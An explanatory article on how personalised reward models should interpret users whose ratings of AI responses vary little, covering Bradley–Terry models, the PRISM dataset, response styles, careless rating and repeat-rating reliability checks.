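# Low-variance users in personalised reward models: telling weak preferences from unreliable ratings

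## How reward models learn from many people's ratings

A personalised reward model uses a person's past ratings and everyone else's to predict how much that person will like an AI system's response. Developers use its predictions to train or steer an assistant. If a person has rated thirty responses and given each a score between 66 and 74 out of 100, what should developers infer about that person?

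A person whose ratings vary little may hardly care which response they get. They may also care a good deal but use only a narrow part of the scale, so that 74 is high praise. Raj (2026) points out in *PEBS* that raters compress, stretch and shift the scale. Or the responses may have been nearly the same, or the person may have clicked through without reading them. These explanations call for different treatment. If the developer mistakes a narrow scale for indifference, the assistant will ignore real tastes, and if the developer takes small differences seriously when the person wasn't reading, it will cater to tastes that nobody has.

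Scores this close together are uncommon. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed the ratings of 1,396 people in PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with AI systems. When participants scored competing answers to the same prompt, the median gap between their highest and lowest scores was 52 points. For the person above, the gap is never more than 8. Such a person is a low-variance user, meaning someone whose scores across different responses have a small standard deviation compared with other users' scores. How these scores are interpreted matters in practice because personalisation is now a standard feature of AI services with hundreds of millions of users, according to Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *PRISM-X*.

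### From human judgements to a reward

Human judgements enter a language model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes three stages. First, developers take a model that has already learnt to predict text and fine-tune it on good answers that people have written. Second, they ask people to compare alternative answers to the same prompt, which is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and fit a reward model to those comparisons. The reward model is commonly a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Third, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. The penalty is there because optimisation can push the language model towards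 answers that score well only through the reward model's mistakes.

People can judge responses by rating them or by comparing them in pairs. A rating gives one response a number, while a comparison records only which of two responses the person preferred. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, chose ratings partly because they show how strongly someone prefers one answer to another, and because researchers can turn ratings into rankings but cannot recover ratings from rankings. They also acknowledge that rating takes more mental effort, which adds noise, and that a score of 70 may mean different things to different people.

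Converting scores into comparisons discards the size of the differences between them, which matters a great deal for a low-variance user. Suppose the 66–74 user scores four responses 66, 68, 72 and 74, and another user scores the same four responses 5, 40, 70 and 95. Each user's scores yield six pairs, and every pair has the same winner for both users, so they appear equally decisive.

The usual way to get from comparisons to rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y and y′ for two responses, and r(x, y) for the reward of response y. The probability that a person prefers y to y′ is then

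P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If y has a reward of 1.5 and y′ a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose y in 73% of comparisons. A difference of 3 gives about 95%, and no difference gives 50%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

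The predicted preference depends only on the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same 73% as any other pair one point apart, so comparison data cannot reveal an absolute level of quality, as Liu, Sun and Shi explain in their survey. Comparisons also hide how each person uses the scale. Raj describes each rater by an offset, the rater's baseline score, and a slope, the number of points the rater's score moves when the reward model's score moves by one unit. As long as the slope is positive, turning scores into winners and losers removes both. This is useful if scale use is regarded as a nuisance, but it also removes the one feature that made the 66–74 user stand out.

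A common extension lets people differ in how closely their choices follow the rewards. Liu and colleagues write it as σ(β(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))), where each annotator has their own β, which researchers interpret as reliability or expertise. If an annotator has β = 0.1 and the reward difference is 1, the probability of choosing the higher-reward response is about 0.52, close to a coin toss. The probability is the same for an annotator with β = 1 and a reward difference of 0.1. The first annotator has ordinary preferences but chooses erratically, while the second chooses carefully but has almost no preference. Because β and the reward difference enter the formula only as a product, no number of comparisons can distinguish these two people without a further assumption or another kind of evidence.

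### What happens when everyone's ratings go into one model

So far the reward r(x, y) has not depended on who is asking. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with an example in which 51% of the audience prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other. A developer who does not distinguish between users can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of people dissatisfied every time, or give each answer in proportion to its popularity, which leaves everybody dissatisfied about half of the time.

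In the Bradley–Terry model, a 51% preference corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.04, so the pooled model rates the two answers as practically equal. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization (2026)* describes the same effect with two users, one who wants a formal reply and one who wants a casual one. Their preferences cancel out, so the two replies get nearly equal rewards and the result suits neither user.

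Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that when many people judge the same two responses, the probability a pooled reward model learns for each response is its share of the votes. They call this majority voting, although the reward model itself retains the vote share. The minority loses out at the next step, when the language model learns to favour whichever response has the higher reward. The pooled model's error is also larger for the minority. If 80% of users always prefer y and 20% always prefer y′, the pooled probability of preferring y is 0.8, which is off by 0.2 for a member of the majority and by 0.8 for a member of the minority.

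However, a reward difference near zero can reflect either disagreement between people or weak preferences, and this ambiguity is central for low-variance users. In one hypothetical town, 51% of residents always choose y and 49% always choose y′. In another, nobody cares much, and each resident picks y 51% of the time. Pooling one choice from each resident gives the same data and the same reward difference, 0.04, in both towns, yet personalisation helps only in the first. Barreto and colleagues describe the decision as a game in which the player may choose an answer either before or after learning who the user is. A player who chooses before can match the user's choice at most 51% of the time in either town. Choosing after raises that to 100% in the divided town but leaves it at 51% in the indifferent one.

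The assumption behind pooling has a name. Li and colleagues call it preference uniformity: the probability that a user prefers y to y′ is the same whoever the user is. They think it reasonable for matters such as factuality and safety, where people broadly want the same thing, and undesirable for matters such as style. To drop the assumption, the developer replaces r(x, y) with r(x, y, u), where u stands for the user:

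P(y ≻ y′ | x, u) = σ(r(x, y, u) − r(x, y′, u)).

The only extra data needed is a label on each judgement showing which person made it, and the label can be an anonymous number. Li and colleagues also allow u to include text, such as a user's description of what they want.

The reward r(x, y, u) can be treated as the sum of a population term, which everyone shares, and a per-user term, which is fitted to one person, though actual systems combine the two in various ways. When the per-user term is zero, the model predicts that the person has average tastes, not that they have none. If the population term favours y by 2 points of reward, the per-user term has to be −2 to represent an indifferent user, so that the total difference is zero. A model therefore needs evidence about a person to predict indifference, and does not default to it when evidence is thin.

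Barreto and colleagues show that if all users have the same preferences, a model that uses u to distinguish between them cannot predict any better and will generally need more training examples to do equally well. They also derive a bound on the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on the whole population, including people who gave no ratings. With a fixed number of raters, the bound never shrinks to zero, however many examples each rater supplies. For a fixed number of examples, it is tightest when every example comes from a newly sampled rater. Collecting one judgement per person is therefore a good way to learn about a population, but it is unsuitable for studying low-variance users because it gives no information about how much each person's scores vary.

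### The PRISM dataset

Much of the evidence about individual raters comes from the PRISM dataset, because it links every rating to a particular person and contains enough ratings from each person to study them separately. Kirk and colleagues collected it in November and December 2023 from 1,500 English speakers, whom they recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38, though almost half lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. After completing a survey about their background and what they wanted from AI, they held conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two on any topic, two on something important to the participant, and two on something controversial in their community.

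Participants began each conversation by writing their own prompt. Up to four different models answered it, and the participant rated each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not display the number, since people who see their earlier scores may anchor on them. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, with ties broken at random. At each later turn, the participant rated two responses from that model. The researchers instructed the models to keep answers to around 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings and participants would not tire.

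Participants rated answers from four different models in the opening turn of each conversation, then two answers per turn from the model they had picked as the best. This produced 68,371 rated responses in 8,011 conversations. Most participants used a wide range of the scale in the opening turn and a much narrower one afterwards. Kirk and colleagues expected this, since two answers from one model resemble each other more than answers from four different models. If no answers are missing, a two-turn conversation contains four opening ratings and two later ones, while a ten-turn conversation contains four opening ratings and eighteen later ones. Someone who has long conversations can therefore have a small overall standard deviation without being any less discriminating than other people, so a fair comparison between users should keep opening and later turns apart.

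The slider also affected the scores, which cluster at its two ends, 1 and 100, and at 50, where it starts. A score of 50 may be a deliberate middling rating, or the user may not have made a judgement.

### Three meanings of "little variation"

When researchers say that ratings vary little, they may mean that one user gives different responses similar scores, that different users agree about which responses are better, or that one user gives the same response the same score when rating it again. These meanings are easy to confuse, so an invented example is useful. Four people rate the same two responses on Monday and again on Friday.

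| Rater | Response A, Monday | Response A, Friday | Response B, Monday | Response B, Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 74 | 74 | 66 | 66 |
| Ben | 66 | 66 | 74 | 74 |
| Cara | 73 | 67 | 68 | 72 |
| Dev | 95 | 95 | 20 | 20 |

Ana, Ben and Cara all give scores between 66 and 74. Ana and Ben have opposite preferences, so close scores do not imply that users agree. Comparing only their average scores would miss this difference, because both average exactly 70. Close scores do not imply repeatability either, since Cara's scores are as close together as Ana's, but she preferred A on Monday and B on Friday. Dev prefers the same response as Ana, although his scores are 75 points apart and hers are 8 points apart.

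Neither widely spread nor closely grouped scores guarantee that a person would give the same ratings again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences (2026)* reports that one PRISM participant scored the same suitable reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Scores can also repeat perfectly without reflecting any preference, since a person who never touches the slider will score 50 every time.

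Measuring each kind of variation also requires different data. Close scores are visible in a single user's ratings. To measure agreement, a researcher needs several people's judgements of the same or very similar responses, but PRISM participants wrote their own prompts and so generally rated different responses. Kirk and colleagues did find clusters where people had asked essentially the same question, such as whether God exists, and preferences still differed within them. Measuring repeatability requires the same person to rate the same response more than once. The PRISM procedure has no step for this, so repeats occur only where a participant happened to receive an identical answer again.

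## What can make one person's ratings vary little

Raj's offset and slope give a simple model of how a person arrives at a score:

score = offset + slope × quality + noise.

Quality is the shared reward model's score for the response, so it is the same for every user. Noise is everything else that affects a user's rating, including a slip of the hand, a passing mood, and any lasting taste that the shared reward model misses.

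The offset is the same in all of one user's scores, so it has no effect on their spread. Multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, and the variances of unrelated quantities add up. If noise is unrelated to quality, then

within-user variance = slope² × variance of quality + variance of noise.

Neither term can be negative, so a small total limits both. If a user's scores have a standard deviation of 3.9 points, the noise cannot have a standard deviation above 3.9. That is very little compared with the typical error in predicting a PRISM rater's other scores, which is about 23 points even after Raj fits an offset and a slope to each rater, though some of that error comes from stable tastes that the reward model misses. The user's scores could still be unreliable, because reliability depends on how much of the total is noise, and noise could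 account for all 3.9 points.

Three invented users show how differently the same standard deviation can arise.

| User | Slope | SD of quality | SD of noise | SD of scores | Average score gap for two responses 2 units apart in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa | 3 | 1.29 | 0 | 3.9 | 6 points |
| Femi | 15 | 0.26 | 0 | 3.9 | 30 points |
| Gwen | 0 | 1.29 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 points |

Elsa's scores have a standard deviation of 3 × 1.29 = 3.87 points and Femi's of 15 × 0.26 = 3.9, while Gwen's scores vary only through noise. The three users' ratings so far vary by similar amounts. The last column gives the model's predictions for two new responses that differ more. Femi would score them 30 points apart, and Gwen would on average score them the same. Slopes as different as 3 and 15 are plausible, since Raj's estimates for PRISM imply that slopes have a standard deviation of about 5 across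 raters. The variance also doesn't show the direction of a preference, because the slope is squared. A user with a slope of −15, who prefers responses that the reward model scores low, would have the same standard deviation as Femi.

### Weak preferences, narrow scales and similar responses

Elsa's small slope can mean that she cares little about quality, or that she adds few points even when she likes a response much more. Let w be how much more she likes a response when its quality rises by one unit, and c the number of points she adds for each unit of liking. Her slope is c × w. If w is 0.2 and c is 15, the slope is 3 and she is close to indifferent. The slope is also 3 if w is 1 and c is 3, but then she has clear preferences and uses a narrow part of the scale, so we can't tell from the slope alone which is true of her.

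Noise can help distinguish narrow use of the scale from indifference. Suppose Elsa's liking for a response varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 0.5. If she adds 3 points per unit of liking, her ratings have 1.5 points of noise; if she adds 15, they have 7.5. Narrow use of the scale therefore shrinks preference and noise together and leaves reliability unchanged. Indifference shrinks only the preference, so an indifferent person is a low-variance user only if they also give roughly the same rating each time.

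Indifference also differs from having no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, use the term non-attitude for an answer that someone gives without holding any view. They trace the idea to a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which many people answered the same political question almost at random when asked again months later. A model can reasonably learn from a weak preference, such as choosing A over B in 75% of contexts, but a non-attitude contains no preference to learn. Standard models of noisy choice treat both as a preference plus randomness. Non-attitudes can produce widely spread scores as well as close ones, as in the PRISM participant's three ratings of the same reply to "Hello".

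A person's ratings can also vary little because of the subject matter. Ghafouri and colleagues note that greetings and routine factual answers give people little reason to prefer one response over another. A user who asks an assistant only for routine facts may therefore seem indifferent in general, even though they would have firm views about a cover letter or a joke.

Femi's scores are close together because the responses barely differed, as often happens in the later turns of PRISM conversations. Other people would probably have scored them close together too. Femi's slope is also hard to estimate from these ratings, because the estimate becomes less precise as the responses become more alike.

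### Response styles

Survey researchers call habits of scale use "response styles". Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas (2012), in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, define these as tendencies to answer in certain ways regardless of what the question is about. People with a midpoint style favour the neutral option, those with a mild style avoid the ends of the scale, and those with an extreme style favour the ends. People with an acquiescent style agree with statements regardless of their content.

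Midpoint and mild response styles lower the variance of a person's scores, and an extreme style raises it. The closest equivalent to acquiescence when people rate AI responses is generosity. A generous rater has a high offset, which leaves the variance unchanged until the scores start to reach the top of the scale.

If these habits are stable, a developer can learn a user's style from old ratings and adjust for it in new ones. *Subjective data, objective data and the role of bias in predictive modelling* reports that long-term studies have found the habits relatively stable within a person. *Response style behavior* (Kieruj and Moors, 2013) found extreme responding regardless of scale length, and found it reasonably stable across questionnaires, but its evidence for acquiescence was weak. Most of this research uses agree-or-disagree questionnaires, so the findings may not fully apply to a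 slider with no visible numbers.

Response styles also vary between cultures. *Clusters of cultures* cites research that found more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. *The Effect of Extreme Response and Non-extreme Response Styles* reports that Americans may choose the ends of agreement scales more often than people in some other countries. But broad cultural labels are a poor guide to variance. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* describes growing evidence that collectivism, an emphasis on the group over the individual, goes with acquiescent, extreme and midpoint styles. An extreme style widens the spread of scores and a midpoint style narrows it, so a developer who knows only that a user comes from a collectivist culture can't predict whether that user's scores will vary a lot or a little.

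Most of the variation in how people use rating scales is between people within the same culture. *Identifying differences in the experience of (in)authenticity* compared Western, South Asian, East Asian and South-East Asian participants. Cultural group explained 9% of the variance in extreme responding and 11% of the variance in acquiescence. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency predicted raters' slopes and offsets in PRISM. After he corrected for the number of tests, only the link between gender and offset remained, and it explained less than 2% of the variance. Rescaling everyone from one country in the same way would therefore leave most narrow-scale users uncorrected, and might also remove real differences in taste between countries.

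The range of scores someone uses can also depend on what they think about the subject. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) describes research in which people who had learnt more about differences between countries gave more extreme answers to questions about behaviour, probably because they were more confident. Similarly, a user who gives moderate scores may be unsure of their judgement rather than habitually avoiding the ends of the scale.

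### Scores at the top of the scale, and straightlining

The equation for a score doesn't account for the limits of the scale. A fourth user, Hugo, has a slope of 15, an offset of 100 and no noise, and rates four responses with qualities of −0.6, 0.2, 1 and 1.8. The equation gives scores of 91, 103, 115 and 127, with a standard deviation of 13.4. But the slider stops at 100, so Hugo's actual scores are 91, 100, 100 and 100, with a standard deviation of 3.9. The second and fourth responses get the same score, although he likes the fourth much better.

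The top of the scale hides noise as well as differences in preference. If Hugo's opinion of the fourth response wavered by ten points, he would still give it 100 every time. Identical scores at the maximum are therefore weak evidence that a user's ratings are reliable. The same can happen at the bottom of the scale with a user who dislikes nearly everything.

Straightlining can reduce the variance to zero. *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use* separates perfect straightlining, in which every answer is the same, from partial straightlining, in which unusually many are the same. Partial straightlining may be the better warning sign in a long series, since few people give exactly the same answer throughout. *Careless responding detection revisited* explains that people repeat one option, or stay with neighbouring options, because this takes the least effort and cursor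 movement. In the equation, a straightliner has a slope of zero and almost no noise.

Some careless raters answer in a repeating pattern, such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, according to *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting*. Their scores vary widely, so a developer who looks for careless raters only among low-variance users will miss them.

Contradictory answers often reveal straightlining in questionnaires. *From Willingness to Practice* surveyed 341 primary school teachers using 42 statements, and 29 of them chose the same option for every statement, 27 of them the midpoint. Some statements favoured teaching critical thinking, while others said that schools did not expect it or that teachers lacked the time, so the study treated the identical answers as careless and excluded them.

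*Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* used a similar check, comparing how anxious and how relaxed students said they felt. In the 1.2% of assessments where answers varied least, the two ratings rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.94. This is partly arithmetic, since any two questions will correlate when people give almost the same answer to all of them. But students also reported being about as anxious as they were relaxed, which suggests carelessness.

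Ratings of AI responses rarely contradict one another. A careful user may give four good answers an 80 each because they all deserve it. Identical scores are suspicious only when the responses clearly differ, for instance when one of them answers a different question.

### Why comparisons alone do not settle the matter

A developer could ask users to choose between responses instead of rating them. Choices involve no scale, so narrow scales and ceilings no longer matter. But choices reveal only the product of a user's consistency, β, and the reward difference, so a weak preference still looks like a careless choice. The same ambiguity affects a user's whole set of rewards. Multiply them all by a constant k and divide β by k, and the constant cancels out:

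(β/k) × (k·r(x, y) − k·r(x, y′)) = β(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)).

For example, suppose a user's rewards for three responses are 2, 1 and 0, and β is 0.5. The model predicts that the user will choose the first over the second 62% of the time, the second over the third 62% of the time, and the first over the third 73% of the time. Halving the rewards to 1, 0.5 and 0 and doubling β to 1 leaves all three predictions unchanged.

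Developers get a single answer by fixing either β or the overall size of the rewards in advance. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the ordinary Bradley–Terry model follows from a more general one when, among other assumptions, the scale of the noise is set to one. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives each user their own reward weights but assumes the same function turns rewards into choices for everyone. A user who chooses erratically then gets small weights, as if their preferences were weak.

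*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user by weights on several qualities of a response and requires the weights to add up to one. A separate number, the temperature, describes how loosely the user's choices follow those weights. Because the weights cannot all be small, the model has to give an indifferent user a high temperature, as if the user were choosing erratically. A model that fixes the temperature instead can describe exactly the same choices with small weights.

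Economists faced this problem when studying how consumers choose between products. In *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, Hess and Train (2017) compare several models and show that none can separate differences in consistency from differences in taste. Hess and Rose (2012) had already called attempts to do this "misguided" in *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?* Some widely used models include a parameter that researchers read as differences in consistency. Hess and Train point out that it also captures any other correlation between tastes, such as when people who respond strongly to appliance rebates also respond strongly to cheap financing.

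Noise can be defined as the influence of anything the researcher has left out of the model. Under this definition, a user whose choices look inconsistent may be choosing carefully on the basis of something the reward model does not measure, such as humour.

Comparisons show a user's relative priorities. If a user's choices respond twice as strongly to accuracy as to brevity, that ratio does not depend on β. A user who chooses decisively on accuracy but almost evenly on style seems to be paying attention, so indifference to style is the natural explanation. This reasoning assumes that β is the same in all of the user's comparisons.

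Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, questions the assumption that β is the same for every comparison, because people may notice some differences between responses and miss others. A choice can be difficult because the two responses are about equally good, or because the important difference is hard to see, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. In both cases, people's choices may split close to 50–50, and the Bradley–Terry model treats the responses as nearly equal.

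Uneven attention can even put the fitted rewards in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, response A is better than B, and B is better than C, but people notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other differences. Suppose A beats each of the others 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. If each pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks B above A, although A usually beats both B and C. The model gives each response a single reward, and B's frequent wins over C raise its reward above A's.

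Weak signals also require a lot of data. Xing derives a minimum number of independent choices needed to tell which of two responses a person prefers. If the product of β and the reward difference is 0.1, the person chooses the preferred response about 52% of the time, and identifying it with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 325 choices. Few users will compare the same two responses that many times. Even if they did, the developer would learn only which response they prefer and the size of β times the reward difference.

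A researcher can separate consistency from the size of the difference only by knowing one of them from another source. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which the difference was known because the experimenters had set it. Twenty-five people made 31,854 comparisons between two tilted bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle. The slope relating choices to the true difference ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. With a difference of one step and no bias towards either side, the least consistent participant would choose correctly 61% of the time and the most consistent 94%. People judging AI responses may differ less or more in consistency, since judging angles also depends on eyesight and involves no personal taste.

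Nobody can set how much more a person actually likes one response than another. The closest substitute is to use a pair in which one answer is plainly wrong, so any attentive person should prefer the other.

### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can affect the same user. For example, a generous rater may also use a narrow range of scores and see similar responses. The table lists each cause separately and adds Xing's case of differences that a user overlooks. Repeated ratings and response times, covered in the next section, can provide further evidence.

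| Cause | What the scores look like | Extra observation that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Close scores for responses that other people score far apart | In direct choices the user picks each response about equally often, even after someone points out the differences, but rejects a plainly wrong answer |
| Narrow use of the scale | Close scores that keep the same order | In direct choices the user consistently picks the higher-scored response, and much weaker responses still score only a few points lower |
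| Responses that barely differ | Close scores from nearly everyone | The user's scores spread out when the responses are more varied |
| Scores piled at the top | Many scores at the maximum, with variation only below it | Much weaker responses score far lower, and in direct choices the user consistently prefers some top-scored responses to others |
| Straightlining | The same or neighbouring scores whatever the responses | A plainly wrong answer gets the usual score |
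| Overlooked differences | Close scores where the important difference is hard to see | The scores move apart once someone points out the difference |

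## Testing whether a low-variance user's ratings are reliable

The most direct way to test a user's ratings is to have the user rate some of the same items again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items. At least 20 other items should come in between so that annotators cannot rely on remembering their earlier score, and a separate session is better. In their example, five annotators rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

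They also advise at least 15–20 repeats per annotator. Repeating 5% of items easily meets this minimum for someone who rates 2,000, because it gives 100 repeats. PRISM participants rated fewer than 50 responses each on average, so 5% would give two or three repeats, and 20 repeats would add about 40% to their work. Testing therefore adds proportionally much more work for ordinary users than for professional annotators.

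### Why people give the same response different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases in which a participant scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases, with an average gap of 35 points, and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | What produces the score | Example from PRISM | Cases | Average gap |
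|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view but answers anyway | An accurate explanation of geocaching rules scored 89 and 15 | 25 (57%) | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgement on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 (32%) | 33.1 |
| Measurement artifact | Something goes wrong in the rating process, such as confusion about the task | An answer that only repeated the question scored 47 and 1 | 4 (9%) | 31.0 |
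| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 (2%) | 22.0 |

Constructed preferences are the hardest of these to interpret. The reply about Kanye West can seem balanced or evasive, and the score depends on which thought occurs to the person first. The score reflects some of what the person values, but it may not predict the person's next score.

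The data don't give a base rate for non-attitudes, because the figure of 57% is a share of inconsistent repeats only. The search began with pairs that differed by at least 15 points, so it left out every repeat that a participant scored consistently. The same pool also held 547 pairs with smaller gaps, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many of those were exact repeats. The share of exact repeats that participants scored inconsistently could therefore be anywhere from 7% (44 of 591, if all 547 were exact repeats) to 100% (if none were).

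The sorting also depends on judgement. All 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classed as non-attitudes, largely because the coding rules treated the lack of any plausible basis for a preference as the mark of a non-attitude.

In some of the cases, a participant who saw two identical answers together may simply have scored one and left the other slider at its starting position of 50. After the opening turn, PRISM participants rated two answers from the same model together, and a model can easily give the same reply to "Hello" twice. Ghafouri and colleagues print nine PRISM examples, four of which include a score of exactly 50. They describe the ratings as coming from separate occasions, but anyone with the data could check whether both scores belong to the same turn.

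### Two inconsistency rates that seem to conflict

The pool contained 683 pairs of similar items that the same participant had scored. In 136 of these pairs (19.9%), the two scores differed by 15 points or more. Yet Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs. Both figures can be correct if a few participants supplied many consistent pairs and many supplied one or two inconsistent ones.

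The appendices suggest another explanation, that the median of 56.4% probably comes from a larger pool of pairs used in a robustness check. That pool has 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, and 54.9% of them differ by 15 points or more, so a median of 56.4% would be unremarkable there. The median for PluriHarms, a second dataset in the paper, probably also comes from a larger pool. The main analysis of PluriHarms used seven pairs of prompts, so an annotator who rated all of them could be inconsistent on two (28.6%) or three (42.9%), but could not have a rate between those. The reported median is 36.7%, which is 11 out of 30, and the robustness check includes a pool with an average of 30 pairs per annotator.

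The larger PRISM pool may consist mainly of pairs of different answers to the same prompt. PRISM has 8,011 opening turns with up to four answers each, so there are at most 48,066 such pairs. A gap of 15 points between two different answers usually means the participant preferred one of them. Unless the pool turns out to contain something else, the 56.4% is not evidence that the typical participant is unreliable.

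The 19.9% figure is safer, though it has a milder form of the same problem. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompt or the response was similar but not identical, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference.

### Why a fixed threshold misjudges low-variance users

A threshold of 15 points is also easier for some users to meet than for others. The person from the first section scores everything between 66 and 74, so no two of their scores can differ by more than 8 points. They would look perfectly consistent even if they chose scores in that range at random.

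Suppose each rating contains an independent error with standard deviation s. The difference between two ratings of the same response then has a standard deviation of s√2. The table compares an invented user whose scores vary little and are pure noise with one whose scores vary widely and are mostly genuine.

| | Narrow and random | Wide and mostly reliable |
|---|---|---|
| SD of scores | 4 | 25 |
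| Reliability | 0 | 0.8 |
| SD of noise | 4 | 11.2 |
| SD of gap between repeats | 5.7 | 15.8 |
| Repeats at least 15 points apart | 0.8% | 34% |

The threshold flags the reliable user about forty times as often as the random one. Ghafouri and colleagues also tried a separate threshold for each annotator, set at one standard deviation of that person's gaps. This removes the effect of scale use, but it also removes the effect of reliability. If the gaps follow a bell curve, about 32% of them exceed one standard deviation, however noisy the person is.

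Survey researchers have proposed two indices based on the standard deviation of a person's answers, and whether a low or a high value suggests careless answering depends on which questions are compared. *Intra-individual Response Variability as an Indicator of Insufficient Effort Responding* (Dunn, Heggestad and colleagues, 2018) treats a low standard deviation across questions on many subjects as a sign of carelessness, because an attentive person's answers should differ. *The Inter-Item Standard Deviation (ISD)* (Marjanovic, Holden and colleagues, 2015) uses questions that measure the same trait, which an attentive person should answer similarly, so it treats a high standard deviation as a sign of random answering.

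For ratings of AI responses, this means that scores for different responses should spread out and scores for the same response should not. Dividing one spread by the other gives a measure of reliability:

reliability = 1 − (mean squared gap between repeats) / (mean squared gap between different responses).

The numerator is twice the variance of the noise, and the denominator is twice the variance of all the user's scores. For the narrow, random user, the ratio is 32/32 = 1, so the reliability is 0. For the wide user, it is 250/1,250 = 0.2, so the reliability is 0.8. Using the scale narrowly doesn't affect the reliability, because it shrinks both kinds of gap by the same factor.

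Each cell in the next table gives the range that would contain 95% of estimates if the noise follows a bell curve and the developer already knows the user's overall variance. The true ranges are somewhat wider with only about 50 ratings to estimate that variance from.

| Repeats | True reliability 0 | True reliability 0.5 | True reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.05 to 0.68 | −0.02 to 0.84 | 0.59 to 0.94 |
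| 20 | −0.71 to 0.52 | 0.15 to 0.76 | 0.66 to 0.90 |
| 50 | −0.43 to 0.35 | 0.29 to 0.68 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

A reliability estimate falls below zero when a user's repeat ratings of the same response happen to differ more than their ratings of different responses. Twenty repeats are enough to distinguish a random user from one with a reliability of 0.8, which fits the advice to collect 15–20. Distinguishing 0.5 from 0.8 takes about 50. A developer who can't collect that many from any one user can pool repeats across users. Two repeats from each of 200 low-variance users would give a good estimate of how noisy the group's ratings are, but wouldn't show which users' ratings are noisy.

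The repeated responses should vary in quality. A careful user who sees only responses that barely differ will have low measured reliability, because noise makes up most of the variance in their ratings. The measure is also undefined for someone who scores everything 50, because it divides zero by zero.

### Reworded items

Rewording an item tests whether a score depends on the content or the phrasing. Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms* for this test, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). No prompt appeared twice, but seven pairs were similar.

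Ghafouri and colleagues judged the prompts in three of the pairs to be equivalent, but the annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of the 281 comparisons within those pairs. In the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly worse, for example because it described animal cruelty more graphically. In 7.9% of these comparisons, the annotator scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher.

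People can disagree about whether two wordings are equivalent. One pair of prompts is about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one annotator scored them 100 and 0. But the average scores also differed widely, at 79.6 and 64.7, so many people may have read the first prompt, which mentions ignoring alarms, as more dangerous. A pair about finding security flaws in an app is better evidence of inconsistency, because the average scores were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, but 22% of annotators scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart.

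People judge AI responses partly on their wording, so someone who scores two paraphrases differently may prefer one style. Keeping the response the same and rewording the question is safer, for instance by asking whether the response is helpful and later whether it assists the user effectively.

### Does inconsistency change the overall verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked whether inconsistent annotators affect the overall results in PluriHarms. For each annotator, they took the variance of the scores for prompts on one theme, such as child harm, and divided it by the variance of the scores for the same number of prompts drawn at random from that person's ratings. A ratio of 1 means that the person's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Annotators with higher ratios gave lower harm scores on average (correlation −0.65). The more consistent half of annotators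 scored prompts 13.2 points higher than the other half.

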